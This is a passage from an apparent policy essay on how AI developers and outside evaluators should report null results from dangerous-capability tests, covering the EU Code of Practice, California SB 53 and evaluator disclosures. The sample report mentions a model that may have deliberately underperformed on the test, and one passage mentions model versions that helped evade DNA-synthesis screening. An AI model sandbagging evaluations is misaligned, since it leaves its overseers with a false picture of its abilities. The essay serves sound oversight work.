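The reasons for secrecy apply to particular details, which a developer can usually leave out while still reporting the rest of the item. For example, it can black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question and still show how hard the question is. McCaslin and colleagues also give full marks for a sensitive item if the developer shows it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms in the report what it saw. This works only if the party has the expertise and freedom to object. The confirmation is much more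 useful if the party states that it found the evidence convincing, not just that it saw it.

Safety and trade secrecy don't justify leaving the number of attempts, the confidence bound or the date of the test out of a report. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that a model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. A company might reasonably keep a detection rate secret if publishing it would show attackers which dangers its tests tend to miss, but then it should say that it has measured the rate and name who checked it.

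### What the law requires

The most detailed official list of what a report should contain is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the Code is voluntary, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

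A developer that signs the Code agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and give "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would stop holding. A developer reporting a null result might write, for example, that the finding would no longer hold if a new scaffold doubled the model's score.

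The Code also covers much of STREAM's list, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how its scores compare with people's. The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for the developer to show only the examples that suit it, and readers might see from the samples that a model refused or misread the task.

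The Code is less strict about uncertainty. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words, such as the Code's own example, "probability: unlikely". Readers differ widely on what "unlikely" means. However, the safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To account for that accuracy properly, a developer would have to track how often its earlier judgements were wrong.

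California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates to September 29, 2025, carries civil penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's reports go to the public, a basic difference from the European rules. The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legal text, Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires these companies to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

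| Question about the report | EU Code | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it? | The AI Office sees almost everything; the public gets a summary where needed | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Must it estimate the probability of harm? | Yes, in numbers or words | No |
| Must it state when the conclusion would stop holding? | Yes | No |
| When must the developer update it or write a new one? | When something seriously undermines the justification, and usually every six months for its most capable models | When it releases a new or substantially modified model |

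The last row matters for results that can become outdated. Under the Code, better tools, more computing power per task, a serious incident or a better testing method can be grounds for a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed. In California, a developer doesn't have to publish a new report just because users have found a better way to use an old model.

The Code also covers null results that rest on comparisons between models. A developer may skip some tests for a model that is similar to one whose risks it has already found acceptable. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on basic benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or run the skipped tests. This deadline stops an outdated result from supporting newer ones indefinitely,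 although six months is a long time to leave a dangerous model on the market with reduced testing.

A California rule could apply directly to a report that gives only a null result. It prohibits a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. "No successful attempts were observed" might break this rule if the developer knew that the model had refused every task, or if it had run the test five times and published only the run with no successes. It would be much harder to argue that omitting a confidence bound breaks the rule.

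The law allows companies to remove trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety. Counsel Stack's text requires them to keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The description at least lets readers tell whether a test is absent because the company removed it or because the company never ran it.

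### What outside evaluators should disclose

The strength of a null result from an outside evaluator depends on how much access the evaluator had. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio gives the dates when it received the model, sent its first findings, got updated versions and finished. The assessment took 15 weekdays, and the updated versions arrived only a week before the end. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. SecureBio already had its benchmarks, so it probably needed less time than an evaluator with a new method would.

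It also states which version of Astra produced each result. This matters because some versions refused to help evade DNA-synthesis screening and others did not, so neither "the model refused" nor "the model helped" would be true of every version.

OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. Without such advice, an outside evaluator may fail to bring out an ability. SecureBio still kept control of its methods, because an evaluator without that control may run only the tests that the developer likes. SecureBio also compared its assessment with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations.

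Readers also need to know who controls publication. METR, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to edit or redact its work.

Selective publication is a risk with outside tests too, since a developer could hire five evaluators and release only the reports of no danger. Outside evaluators should therefore disclose any right the developer has to block or edit their reports, and the developer should list everyone who tested the model. A right to edit is more worrying than a right to block a single report, because it lets the developer keep the reassuring findings and cut the others.

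Under the Code, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who test a model after its release and follow the Code's rules, and may not delay publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. For tests before release, developers must pass on the evaluators' reports in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality agreements, an exception that could cover a great deal.

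### The bare sentence, rewritten

The evaluator in the invented test could replace "no successful attempts were observed" with a paragraph like the one below. It assumes a 10 percent chance that the test doesn't work. It also assumes a developer that considers a wrongful release 30 times as bad as a needless delay, and so accepts a probability of danger of up to about 3 percent.

> There is about a 10 percent chance that this model is dangerous, meaning that it would succeed in at least 5 percent of attempts at tasks of this kind. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 2 to 33 percent. On March 2, a version of the model without refusal training tried 20 different tasks once each, with internet access, standard software tools and four hours per task. It completed none. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under these conditions is below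 14 percent, which does not rule out danger. We calculate that the test would detect a model with a 5 percent success rate about 58 percent of the time. We have not checked this figure on a model known to have the capability, and the model we tested may have deliberately underperformed. Before the test, we put the chance of danger at 20 percent, based on similar models. We will keep the extra safeguards. If we confirm one success, we will treat the model as dangerous. If it fails another 45 attempts, we will lower our estimate to about 3 percent and reconsider the safeguards. This assessment expires on September 2, or sooner if we retrain the model, give it new tools or learn of a method that makes similar models better at these tasks.

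The probability comes first because many people will read only the opening sentence, and a journalist may quote only that sentence. The evaluator gives the prior so that a reader with a different prior, such as 5 or 50 percent, can redo the calculation.

Writing the paragraph also helps the evaluator decide what to do next. Using positive controls to cut the doubt about the test from 10 to 2 percent would lower the estimate only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent, because 20 attempts are too few even for a test that works. Running another 45 clean attempts instead would lower it to 3.2 percent, and doing both would lower it to 1.4 percent. An evaluator with a small budget should run more attempts first.
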